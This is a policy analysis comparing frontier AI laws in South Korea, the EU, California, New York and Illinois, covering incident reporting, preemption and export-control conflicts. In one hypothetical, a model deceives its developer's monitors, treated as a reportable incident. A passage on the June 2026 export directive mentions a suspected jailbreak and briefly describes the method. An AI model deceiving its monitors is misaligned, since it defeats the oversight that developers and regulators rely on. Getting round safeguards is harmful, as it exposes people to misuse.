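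A small model that decides loan applications without human review could be high-impact even if it was trained with far less than 10^26 FLOP. A chatbot trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP might come under Article 32 without being high-impact. If a bank used the chatbot's model to decide loans, both sets of rules could apply, as Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains.

People confuse the two categories partly because their names are similar. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) calls the systems under Article 32 "high-performance AI", while Korea JoongAng Daily uses "high-risk AI" for what the Act calls high-impact. A journalist at a parliamentary forum also used "high-risk", but for models above the compute threshold, according to ZDNet Korea's *조항 손질 나선 AI 기본법…"미래 세대 보호·신뢰 회복까지 담아야"* (2026).

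The high-impact category is narrow too. A ministry official told Kyunghyang Shinmun that a hiring system doesn't count if the personnel department makes the final decision. The government expected few systems to qualify and gave highly automated driving as an example of one that would. Even so, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reported in November that it was still unclear which companies had which duties.

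### Is Article 32 too weak, or a base to build on?

Korean civil society groups called the draft decree's regulation "virtually non-existent", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* (2025). *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, Min's opinion article on the September 2025 draft, makes a similar complaint in its title. The two extra conditions and the mild sanctions seem to explain this weakness better than the compute figure does, because California uses the same figure.

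*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), by the think tank ITIF, calls compute thresholds blunt. It also objects that the Act makes companies file reports about their procedures, and argues that the state should instead judge how their systems perform. The same criticism applies to much of the European and American legislation. To judge performance, however, Korea would need reliable tests and people to run them.

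The government presents the Act as a starting point. Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister responsible for AI policy, told reporters that it reflected "the most basic level of global consensus". SBS News quotes him as saying that the Act isn't perfect and that the ministry will work on amendments while it is in force.

The government could do much of the tightening by decree. It could lower the compute threshold or drop the two extra conditions, and the ministry could make incident deadlines binding through its notice. But only the National Assembly can raise the maximum fine, because it is set in the Act. A stricter decree would bring more companies under the duties, but the fines for neglecting them would still be low.

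The ministry hasn't hurried to use these powers. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) describes a decree amendment, due to take effect in July, that widens the definition of groups who have difficulty using AI and covers public procurement. In November, 김 still listed the same three conditions for Article 32. A research group the ministry set up in March is reviewing the Act, and BSA expects it to consider whether compute is still the right measure. Ministry official Choi Woo-seok told the parliamentary forum that regulation needs careful design because it is hard to undo.

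Legislators have been more active. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August. One, from Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party, would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. Another, from Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party, would make companies limit an AI agent's permissions in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems.

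Kim Sung-won's bill would best address the complaint about the trigger, because it would let officials act on a dangerous model without waiting for it to meet a fixed list of conditions. The bill may have some chance of passing, since Korea's national AI strategy council decided on 6 November to amend the Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*).

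## Does complying with one regime satisfy the others?

None of the regimes accepts compliance with another in place of its own rules, but companies can reuse much of their work because the regimes require similar documents. California, New York and Illinois have each provided for federal rules that might one day be accepted in place of some or all of theirs.

### When a state accepts federal rules instead

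SB 53 lets OES designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for California's incident-reporting rules. The federal document must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and its reporting requirements must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. It doesn't have to require companies to report to California.

A developer that wants to use the substitute declares this to OES. It then meets California's reporting rules by following the federal ones, and violates SB 53 if it doesn't. This could give federal guidance more force, because a company can normally ignore voluntary guidance without penalty, but not after telling OES that it will comply with SB 53 by following it. The company can later withdraw its declaration and return to California's rules.

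The substitute covers only incident reporting. The developer would still have to publish its framework and transparency reports, send OES its summaries on internal use and respect the rights of its safety staff.

New York has nearly the same clause, but the New York State Senate's text also requires a company that reports to a federal agency to send the DFS office a copy at the same time. A federal rule could qualify in one state but not the other. For example, OES could designate a rule with a ten-day deadline because it would be stricter than California's 15 days, but the DFS office probably could not, because New York's deadline is 72 hours.

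Illinois offers developers broader relief than California and New York, but on stricter conditions. Under the Senate-passed bill published by the Illinois General Assembly, a developer that follows a designated federal rule is treated as complying with the whole Act, not just its reporting rules. The federal rule must address catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the Act's and require independent audits that are substantially equivalent or stricter. The state's emergency management agency must designate rules that qualify, whereas the offices in California and New York may choose not to. Thompson Coburn's *Illinois's New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a law firm's summary, confirms that the enacted law kept the clause.

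The Illinois conditions don't mention whistleblowers. A developer might therefore argue that complying with a designated federal law also satisfies its duties to employees, even if that law doesn't protect whistleblowers. A regulator could reply that the clause excuses a developer only "to the extent" that it meets the federal standard, so the developer still has any duties the federal law doesn't cover.

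The states have little to designate so far, because Congress has not passed a frontier AI law and the June 2026 executive order is voluntary.

### No recognition between the EU and the states

The AI Act has no clause that accepts compliance with an American frontier law in place of its own requirements. A company that hasn't signed the Code could offer its California framework as evidence that it complies with the Act by other means, but the Commission would judge the framework against the Act. California doesn't approve frameworks, so the company couldn't cite the state's approval.

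A company could not substitute its EU documents for those a state requires, because the substitution clauses mention only federal rules. All three statutes also state that their duties apply in addition to those under other laws.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a separate bill from SB 315, has a clause that recognises the EU's rules. The bill would protect a developer from liability for critical harms that it didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, if it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which deals with codes of practice, or by signing a testing agreement with a federal agency. The bill would also accept compliance with another state's substantially similar framework. SB 315, the law that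 Governor Pritzker signed, has almost the same name but contains none of these provisions.

### What the states still require from a developer that follows the Code

Suppose a large frontier developer follows the whole Safety and Security chapter of the Code and offers a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP in Europe and all three states. Most of its framework's content should carry over, because the Code covers all ten topics that the states require. The company should still check the framework against the state definition of catastrophic risk, which includes theft or extortion by a model acting without human oversight. This is not one of the Code's four specified risks, although the company should identify it through the Code's wider search for risks.

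The remaining work mostly concerns who receives the information, and when.

| Remaining duty | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the framework itself, marking any redactions | Yes | Yes | From 2028 |
| Publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model | Yes | Yes | Yes, with machine-readable summaries |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments on internal use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
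| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Warn an appropriate authority of an imminent danger to life | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Give safety staff an anonymous channel with monthly updates | Yes | No | Yes |
| File a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | No | No | From 2028 |

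The rule against misleading statements about catastrophic risk also applies in all three states, but it requires no filing.

Publication is probably the largest change for this company. A signatory to the Code could satisfy the AI Office without publishing anything that would satisfy California. CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks, including the Code, and counts publishing the safety framework among the four measures they all share, but they agree less closely on it than that suggests.

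The transparency report should take much less work. The company can summarise the risk assessments from its Model Report, add basic facts such as the supported languages and a contact address, and publish the result in its system card.

A report to the AI Office doesn't count as a report to a state, even when both concern the same event. The states may also require a report when the EU doesn't. If a model deceived its developer's monitors in a way that showed increased catastrophic risk, but harmed nobody and caused no security breach, the developer would have to report the incident in all three states. Under the Code, the same incident might require only an update to the Model Report.

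The outside evaluators that the Code requires can't replace the Illinois auditor, because they test the model while the auditor checks whether the company followed the Illinois rules. The auditor could use the evaluators' reports as evidence that the company ran the tests it promised. But those reports would not show whether the company had published its summaries in a machine-readable format or sent the state its assessments of internal use.

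A framework written for the AI Office might also leave out models that the company uses only for internal research, since these can fall outside the AI Act. The states require the framework to cover such models if they took more than 10^26 FLOP to train.

### What the others require from a developer that follows only SB 53

A company that already complies with SB 53 has little more to do in New York. It must report incidents faster, get the DFS office's agreement if it wants to send internal-use summaries less often than every three months, file its disclosure statement and pay its share of the office's costs. It may also have to expand its framework, since New York requires a description "in detail". In Illinois, the main additional requirement is the audit. The bill that left the Senate also required companies to renew their disclosure statements every year, compared with every two years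 in New York.

The EU's AI Act requires much more than California's SB 53 and covers more models. If a company sells three models in Europe, trained with 4 × 10^25, 9 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, SB 53 covers only the third. The AI Act presumes that all three pose systemic risk, so the company may need to assess two models for which California has never required any documents. It could contest the presumption for the older models if they are no longer among the most advanced.

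For each model that the Act covers, the company must:

- notify the Commission;
- prepare technical documentation and publish a summary of the training content;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks, including ones that SB 53 leaves out, such as mass manipulation of voters;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office;
- answer the AI Office's requests for information and allow it to evaluate the model.

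It also needs a copyright policy and, if it is based outside the EU, a representative there.

If the company signs the Code, it also commits to Model Reports, outside evaluation and the five-day deadline for reporting stolen weights. If it doesn't, it must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. A detailed framework written for California might help, but one that only meets SB 53's minimum probably wouldn't.

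Moving from SB 53 to the EU Code therefore takes much more work than the reverse. A company that follows only SB 53 may have to run new tests, look for new kinds of harm and delay a release. If it already follows the Code, it has usually done the testing that a California framework would describe, and mainly needs to publish and file more. CSIS concludes that the EU regime covers more models, risks and harms than any current state law.

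Freshfields' *Compliance in a Global AI Market* advises companies under both regimes to plan for the differences as well as the overlap. It says that California's incident rules "mirror, but do not replicate" the EU's, but the EU rules it refers to are those for high-risk systems. A signatory that planned around those deadlines could miss the Code's five-day deadline for reporting a stolen model.

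### One document or several?

OpenAI released its Frontier Governance Framework on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315. The law-firm commentary on Mondaq describes the framework as a voluntary structure designed to align with the requirements of California, New York and Illinois. It may not stay voluntary in practice, because if OpenAI uses it as its SB 53 framework, California's Attorney General can seek a penalty when the company fails to follow it.

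In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary policy. This approach lets a company make ambitious promises in the voluntary policy without making them enforceable as part of the compliance framework. However, SB 53's rule against misleading statements covers whatever a company says about managing catastrophic risk, including in a voluntary policy.

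OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's Code of Practice in 2025, while xAI signed only its Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it had to find another way to show that it complied with the AI Act.

A single framework for Europe and the states would save work, and METR's example framework shows roughly what one could look like. But sharing one framework would also increase a company's legal risk in the United States. If the company included the safety margin it uses for the Code in the framework it publishes in California, and later ignored that margin, California could sue even though it never required one. The company would also face the AI Office in Europe. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer a detailed framework for the AI Office and a shorter, vaguer one for the American public, which would give Americans less information than the company had already written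 down.

### A national standard or a costly patchwork?

The three state laws are similar enough that OpenAI sees them as the beginnings of a de facto national framework. The commentary on Mondaq advises developers to build a single compliance programme for all three states. Governor Pritzker of Illinois presented his signing of the state's law as a response to federal inaction. "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation," he said, according to the Daily Herald.

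The state laws can have a national effect because a developer has to publish its framework on a public website, where people in other states can read it too. A frontier developer would also find it hard to avoid California, New York and Illinois while selling to the rest of the country.

But the qualification *de facto* matters, because an official in Texas can read the framework but can't enforce the three laws, and any of the three states could change its law next year.

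A company can handle most of the differences between the regimes by following the strictest rule everywhere. For example, it can meet the RAISE Act's 72-hour deadline by preparing every incident report within 72 hours. The deadline does create extra work, and it is partly why *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's alert, calls the act "another unique state standard". The company would also still face separate filings, fees and regulators.

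The complaint that state laws form a patchwork will be stronger if more states pass laws with different definitions. CSIS lists frontier bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that resemble the existing laws, but only Michigan's requires outside evaluation. New York's DFS office could also add reporting requirements that the other states don't have. California and Illinois both prevent cities from regulating frontier developers' safety separately, so local rules are less likely to add to the patchwork there, but the amended RAISE Act has no such clause.

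More companies will probably also be affected. Crowell & Moring say only a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP today, but cite projections of about 30 in 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A duplicate filing that costs OpenAI very little might matter more to a company that has only just passed the revenue threshold.

The most prominent estimate in this debate is of little use for assessing the frontier laws. In November 2025, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) attributes about $561 billion of this, or 94%, to extra tax revenue that CCIA's chief economist expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and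 productivity.

The figure is therefore not an estimate of what developers spend on compliance. It also covers state AI laws in general, and most of the 131 that CCIA counted as enacted in 2025 have nothing to do with frontier safety. SB 53 doesn't restrict a hospital or bank that wants to adopt AI, so it seems unlikely to account for much of the supposed loss. To show that the frontier laws are costly, someone would need to measure the staff time, fees and delays they cause at the few companies they cover.

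### Can the federal government replace the state laws?

Congress can override state AI laws by passing a statute, but has so far declined to do so. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created the task force to challenge state AI laws and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from certain federal broadband funds.

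The order did not repeal SB 53 or any other state law. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), objects that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. Butler seems right, but an order can still pressure a state through lawsuits and funding.

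Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026, after Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the Act but before any court had ruled. The Act dealt with uses of AI rather than frontier models. The suits may not have been the only reason for the change, but California's legislature could face similar pressure without losing a case.

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission tried another approach, seeking comments on a policy statement under which a federal regulatory scheme would override a state law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to override state law. The commission's argument would be hard to apply to SB 53 anyway, because there is hardly any federal scheme on frontier safety for it to conflict with.

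#### The FRONTIER Act

The main proposal for a federal statute is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. Like the state laws, it covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", a power that none of the three states has given its officials.

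In exchange, section 9(b) of the bill would limit state law in three areas: incident reporting, audits by third parties and transparency about risks. In those areas, states could not place "new substantive obligations" on AI developers. Broadband Breakfast reports that states could still apply their general laws, protect minors, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, and set conditions for what they buy.

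The word "new" could be read in two ways. If it means obligations that a state creates after the federal law passes, SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 might all survive. If it means any obligation beyond the federal ones, the states would lose most of their frontier laws, including Illinois's audit requirement. Whistleblower protection is not one of the three areas, so California's protections for safety staff would probably survive either way.

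How much the public would lose depends on what the federal law requires. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the law should let agencies set formal safety standards and hold companies to them. A weak federal law that also barred the states from acting would be worse than the present arrangement, because only Congress could then fix its weaknesses.

#### The November proposal for a floor

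On 19 November 2026, Trahan published an outline that would turn section 9(b) into "floor preemption", under which federal law would set a minimum and more protective state laws would survive. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. According to Politico's reporting, summarised by Lau and colleagues on 1 December, the new version would also require more incident reports and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

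A federal floor would still leave AI companies with different rules in different states. Suppose Congress required incident reports within five days and an audit every two years. The five-day deadline would replace California's 15-day one, but New York and Illinois would keep their 72-hour deadlines, and Illinois would keep its annual audit. A company that already follows the strictest state rule on each point would gain almost nothing, and would have a federal regulator as well.

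It may also be hard to decide which law is more protective. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline would be stricter than a federal deadline of five days, but a federal law might require reports of stolen weights that have injured nobody, which New York's does not. A company would have to follow the stricter part of each law if courts compared them rule by rule, but a judge comparing them as a whole would have to weigh faster reporting against broader coverage, with little guidance.

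The states' substitution clauses could reduce the duplication. If the federal reporting rules were at least as strict as New York's, OES and the DFS office could both designate them, and a company could file one federal report to satisfy both states, with a copy to New York. The FRONTIER Act's audit requirement might help it qualify in Illinois too. A federal floor combined with these clauses could therefore come close to a single incident-reporting system without taking away the states' power to go further.

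Congress is unlikely to settle this before January 2027, when the new members take their seats and the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats in the new House and 56 in the Senate, a majority in both. But the White House wants a "minimally burdensome national standard", whereas a floor would leave the stricter state laws in place. If Trump vetoed the bill and every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. Scott Wiener, one of the incoming Democrats, now proposes federal safety standards with independent verification and fines.

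## Where do the regimes make demands that conflict?

Only one known conflict between the regimes seems able to force a developer to break one law to obey another. The European Commission can demand access to a model, and US export controls can forbid the developer to provide it. This has not happened yet, but in June 2026 the US government showed it was willing to use such controls on AI models. Most other complaints about conflicting rules concern extra paperwork, or one rule being stricter than another.

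### Duplication, divergence and conflict

Rules duplicate each other when a company has to do the same work twice, such as reporting one incident to two agencies on two forms. They diverge when they set different standards and a company can satisfy both by meeting the stricter one. They conflict when obeying one means breaking the other, so the company can avoid a violation only by leaving one of the markets.

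| Difference | Relation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Separate incident reports to OES, the DFS office, Illinois and the AI Office | Duplication | Each authority wants its own report in its own format |
| Disclosure statements in New York and Illinois | Duplication | Much the same information goes to two offices |
| Representatives in the EU and South Korea | Duplication | A foreign developer may need one in each place |
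| Incident deadlines from 24 hours to 15 days | Divergence | A company that meets the shortest deadline meets them all |
| Compute thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP | Divergence | A company can apply its safety process to every model above the lower figure |
| Broad and narrow definitions of harm | Divergence | One assessment can cover both |
| Public frameworks in the states, confidential ones in the EU | Divergence | The Code lets a company publish what it sends to the AI Office |
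| Annual audit in Illinois | Divergence | No other regime forbids an audit |

CSIS groups the differences in scope under four headings: who has duties, which models are covered, which risks count and how much harm makes a risk catastrophic. A company can follow the broadest rule on each without breaking any law, so none of these differences creates a conflict.

Two regimes conflict only when one government orders what another prohibits, and export controls are the clearest prohibition in this field. Conflicts are rare because frontier AI laws mostly require companies to write, test and report things, and a company can usually meet two such requirements at once. A company can also comply when one government allows what another forbids. For example, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out how the European Commission will use its powers over general-purpose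 models, lets the Commission keep a model off the market in urgent cases before opening formal proceedings. If the US government had approved the same model, the developer could still obey the Commission, because American approval doesn't oblige it to sell.

### The June 2026 export-control directive

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable was for general use, while Mythos was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, for a limited group of users. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including the company's own employees. Anthropic turned both models off for everyone because, according to Techzine's *EU investigates control directive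 of Anthropic AI models*, it had no workable way to separate its users by nationality.

The order took the form of an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. The letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. It required Anthropic to get an individual licence before sharing either model with any foreign national anywhere.

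The government was apparently worried about a jailbreak, a method of getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic says that officials gave it only verbal evidence, and that the method was essentially to ask Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. S&P Global reports that the head of the department's export control bureau told lawmakers the letter was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

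The department let some trusted American organisations use Mythos again in late June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In a letter quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on releases of these and future models, and report malicious activity.

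Lawyers still disagree about whether the order was valid. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out that the letter controlled the models, not particular outputs. The department has previously said that potential access to controlled information doesn't by itself count as releasing it. If that reasoning is right, a developer may not need a licence to let a foreigner use a model, though sending a copy of the weights looks much more like an ordinary export.

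### Could export controls keep the AI Office away from a model?

When the AI Office decides to evaluate a model itself, the provider's representatives "shall provide the access requested", according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. The Commission's July regulation lists what the Office can request, including source code, weights, hosting infrastructure and everything the provider's own employees can access. The provider must also ensure that no "technical or other constraints" materially impede the evaluation, and a missing export licence could well be such a constraint.

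Suppose the Commission demanded the weights of an American model in 2027 while a letter like the one from June was in force, and the Commerce Department refused a licence. The developer would violate American export controls if it handed over the weights, and would violate the AI Act and risk a fine if it didn't. That would be a true conflict, although this conclusion is an inference from the two sets of rules.

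The Commerce Department could resolve the conflict by granting the licence. On the EU side, neither Article 92 nor the July regulation's article on access makes an exception for a provider whose own government forbids it to comply. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting access, which would give the company time to apply for a licence. The access must also suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission might accept access to something less sensitive than the weights. But under the June letter, even ordinary use of the model by a Commission official would have needed a licence.

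The Commission could also appoint an American expert to examine the model in the United States, since its rules on experts cover independence and confidentiality but don't mention nationality. Appointing an American might avoid a ban on foreign nationals, but only partly, because experts must keep the sensitive information they receive available to the Commission, and passing it on could require a separate licence.

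Withdrawing the model from Europe would reduce the conflict without clearly ending it, since the Commission might still want to investigate the period when the model was on sale. The June directive was broad enough to have the same effect as a withdrawal, because nobody in Europe could use the models while it was in force. A narrower control would make a conflict more likely. If Washington let Europeans use a model through a chatbot but prohibited the export of its weights, the model would stay on the EU market and the Commission would have good reason to examine it.

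The directive itself did not legally conflict with Article 92, because the Commerce Department lifted it about five weeks before the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. The July regulation took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

European officials did have trouble negotiating access. Even before the directive, Anthropic had told Brussels that it needed American permission to share Mythos, according to unnamed sources cited in Investor.bg's *Anthropic дава на ЕС достъп до АІ модела си Mythos*. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access to Mythos 5 in September, more than three months after Anthropic first offered it. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that the American restrictions had complicated the talks, which also concerned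 the type and scope of access. ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. It already had access to OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6 Astra, as Boursorama's *L'UE peut enfin accéder à Mythos* notes.

None of this shows how the Commission would respond if a company refused a demand under Article 92. ENISA wanted the models for cyber defence, and Anthropic broke no European law by taking months to agree. A company that took that long to answer a formal demand would probably miss the deadline.

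### A candid filing in Brussels and a softer claim in California

A developer might tell the EU's AI Office that attackers got past a safeguard in one test out of five, and tell Californians that its safeguards are "robust". The document given to the AI Office would be good evidence that the public claim was misleading. California could use that document in a case under SB 53's rule against misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or under the Unfair Competition Law, which the state has already used against OpenAI.

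This is a serious risk for the company, but the laws don't conflict, because none of them requires the softer claim. The company can publish an accurate summary and redact details that would help an attacker. Toning down the version it sends to the Commission wouldn't remove the risk, since the Commission can fine a provider for a misleading answer to a formal request.

California would probably have to get the document from the company. The July regulation restricts what the Commission can disclose from its file in a case that might end in a fine. If the file in a case against one developer included another developer's documents, the first developer's outside lawyers and experts could normally read them in full, but its employees could not. The lawyers and experts could use the documents only in proceedings connected with the AI Act. These restrictions apply to the Commission's file and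 do not appear to prevent California from subpoenaing the company's own copy.

No publicly known case is based on an EU filing, so this exposure is also an inference. If such a case succeeded, lawyers would have a reason to make European filings vaguer, and the AI Office would learn less from them.

### Publishing what another government wants kept secret

A US security agency might object that something in a developer's California transparency report would help an enemy. SB 53 deals with this by allowing redactions that are necessary to protect US national security or to comply with federal law. An agency's request isn't law, so a company that redacted something because of one would have to show that the redaction was necessary for national security.

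SB 53 could conflict with foreign secrecy laws because it allows redactions to comply with federal and state law, but not foreign law. Suppose a foreign government tested a model and that government's law prohibited the developer from revealing that any test had taken place. SB 53 would still require the developer to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. The developer might be able to justify a redaction on public safety grounds, or describe the evaluator so generally that nobody could identify it. If it could do neither, the two laws would conflict.

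That case is hypothetical, and no government is publicly known to have caused such a conflict with a frontier law. In June, Anthropic described the suspected jailbreak in general terms on the day it received the Commerce Department's letter.

The Code's exception for national security law would let a developer omit information from its Model Report if that information is secret under US national security law. Article 92 has no such exception, so the Commission might still demand access to the model that the omitted information describes.

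### Changing a framework that another regulator relies on

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework, which could create a conflict if a European regulator demands something the framework rules out. For example, a company might promise that only its own vetted employees can access unreleased weights, and that it will log every access. The Commission could later demand the weights under Article 92. Its July regulation also lets it require a provider to disable logging that could record what the evaluators do, if necessary to protect the evaluation. If the company complied without changing its framework, it would break both promises, and California could seek a penalty.

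The company can avoid this by changing the framework first. If the Commission gave it 14 days to provide access, the company could adopt an exception for regulators on day 10, provide access on day 14 and publish the new version with its reasons by day 40, meeting California's 30-day deadline. The same steps should work in New York.

The rules therefore differ in a way that could lead a developer into an accidental breach. A careful lawyer would write an exception for the AI Office's evaluators into the framework from the start, and the Office could hardly object to that. The problem is inferred from the texts, and no developer is known to have faced it.

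Disabling the logs could also make it harder for Anthropic to fulfil its undertaking to report malicious activity to the US government, because an intruder who entered through the evaluators' access would be harder to notice. But the Commission can turn off logging only to the extent necessary, and the undertaking, as quoted, doesn't require Anthropic to record everything.

### Delays, lost access and who pays for them

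The June directive hurt customers around the world who had nothing to do with the disputed jailbreak. They lost access to the models without warning, and Anthropic lost business. Critics said the shutdown gave Chinese developers of open models time to catch up, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). A European Commission spokesman said that such measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and cited the episode as a reason for Europe to become less dependent on foreign technology.

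Businesses that had built the models into their products also had to find every use of them. The National Law Review warns that a company could breach such controls if an internal tool passed a foreign employee's request to a restricted model, even if the employee never logged in to the model. A bank with compliance staff can check for this more easily than a small software firm, so the burden may be heavier on customers than on the developer, relative to their size.

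The directive may also have made safety work harder, because it barred Anthropic's foreign staff from the models while the company's duties under SB 53 continued. If a foreign researcher normally led the investigation of an incident, an American colleague would have had to take over, and California's 15-day deadline would still have applied. The two demands don't conflict as long as the company has enough qualified Americans, but they might come close to conflicting at a laboratory whose only expert on a particular biological test was British.

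Reviews before release also cause delays. Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns* reports that the voluntary federal vetting under the June executive order can last up to a month. In June, OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and first offered it to a small group of vetted partners, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Chief executive Sam Altman said he had no objection to extensive safety testing but didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers". OpenAI said such oversight should not become the long-term default.

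A developer can limit the delay by preparing for American and European rules at the same time. If a federal review took 30 days and the evaluations for the EU Code took 20 business days (about four weeks), doing them in sequence would take about 58 days, and doing them at the same time would take 30. But if the federal reviewers asked for new safeguards on the last day, the developer might have to repeat some of the European tests on the altered model. Larger developers can pay for the extra testing, but for a start-up that needs revenue from its new model, the delay may cost more than the tests.
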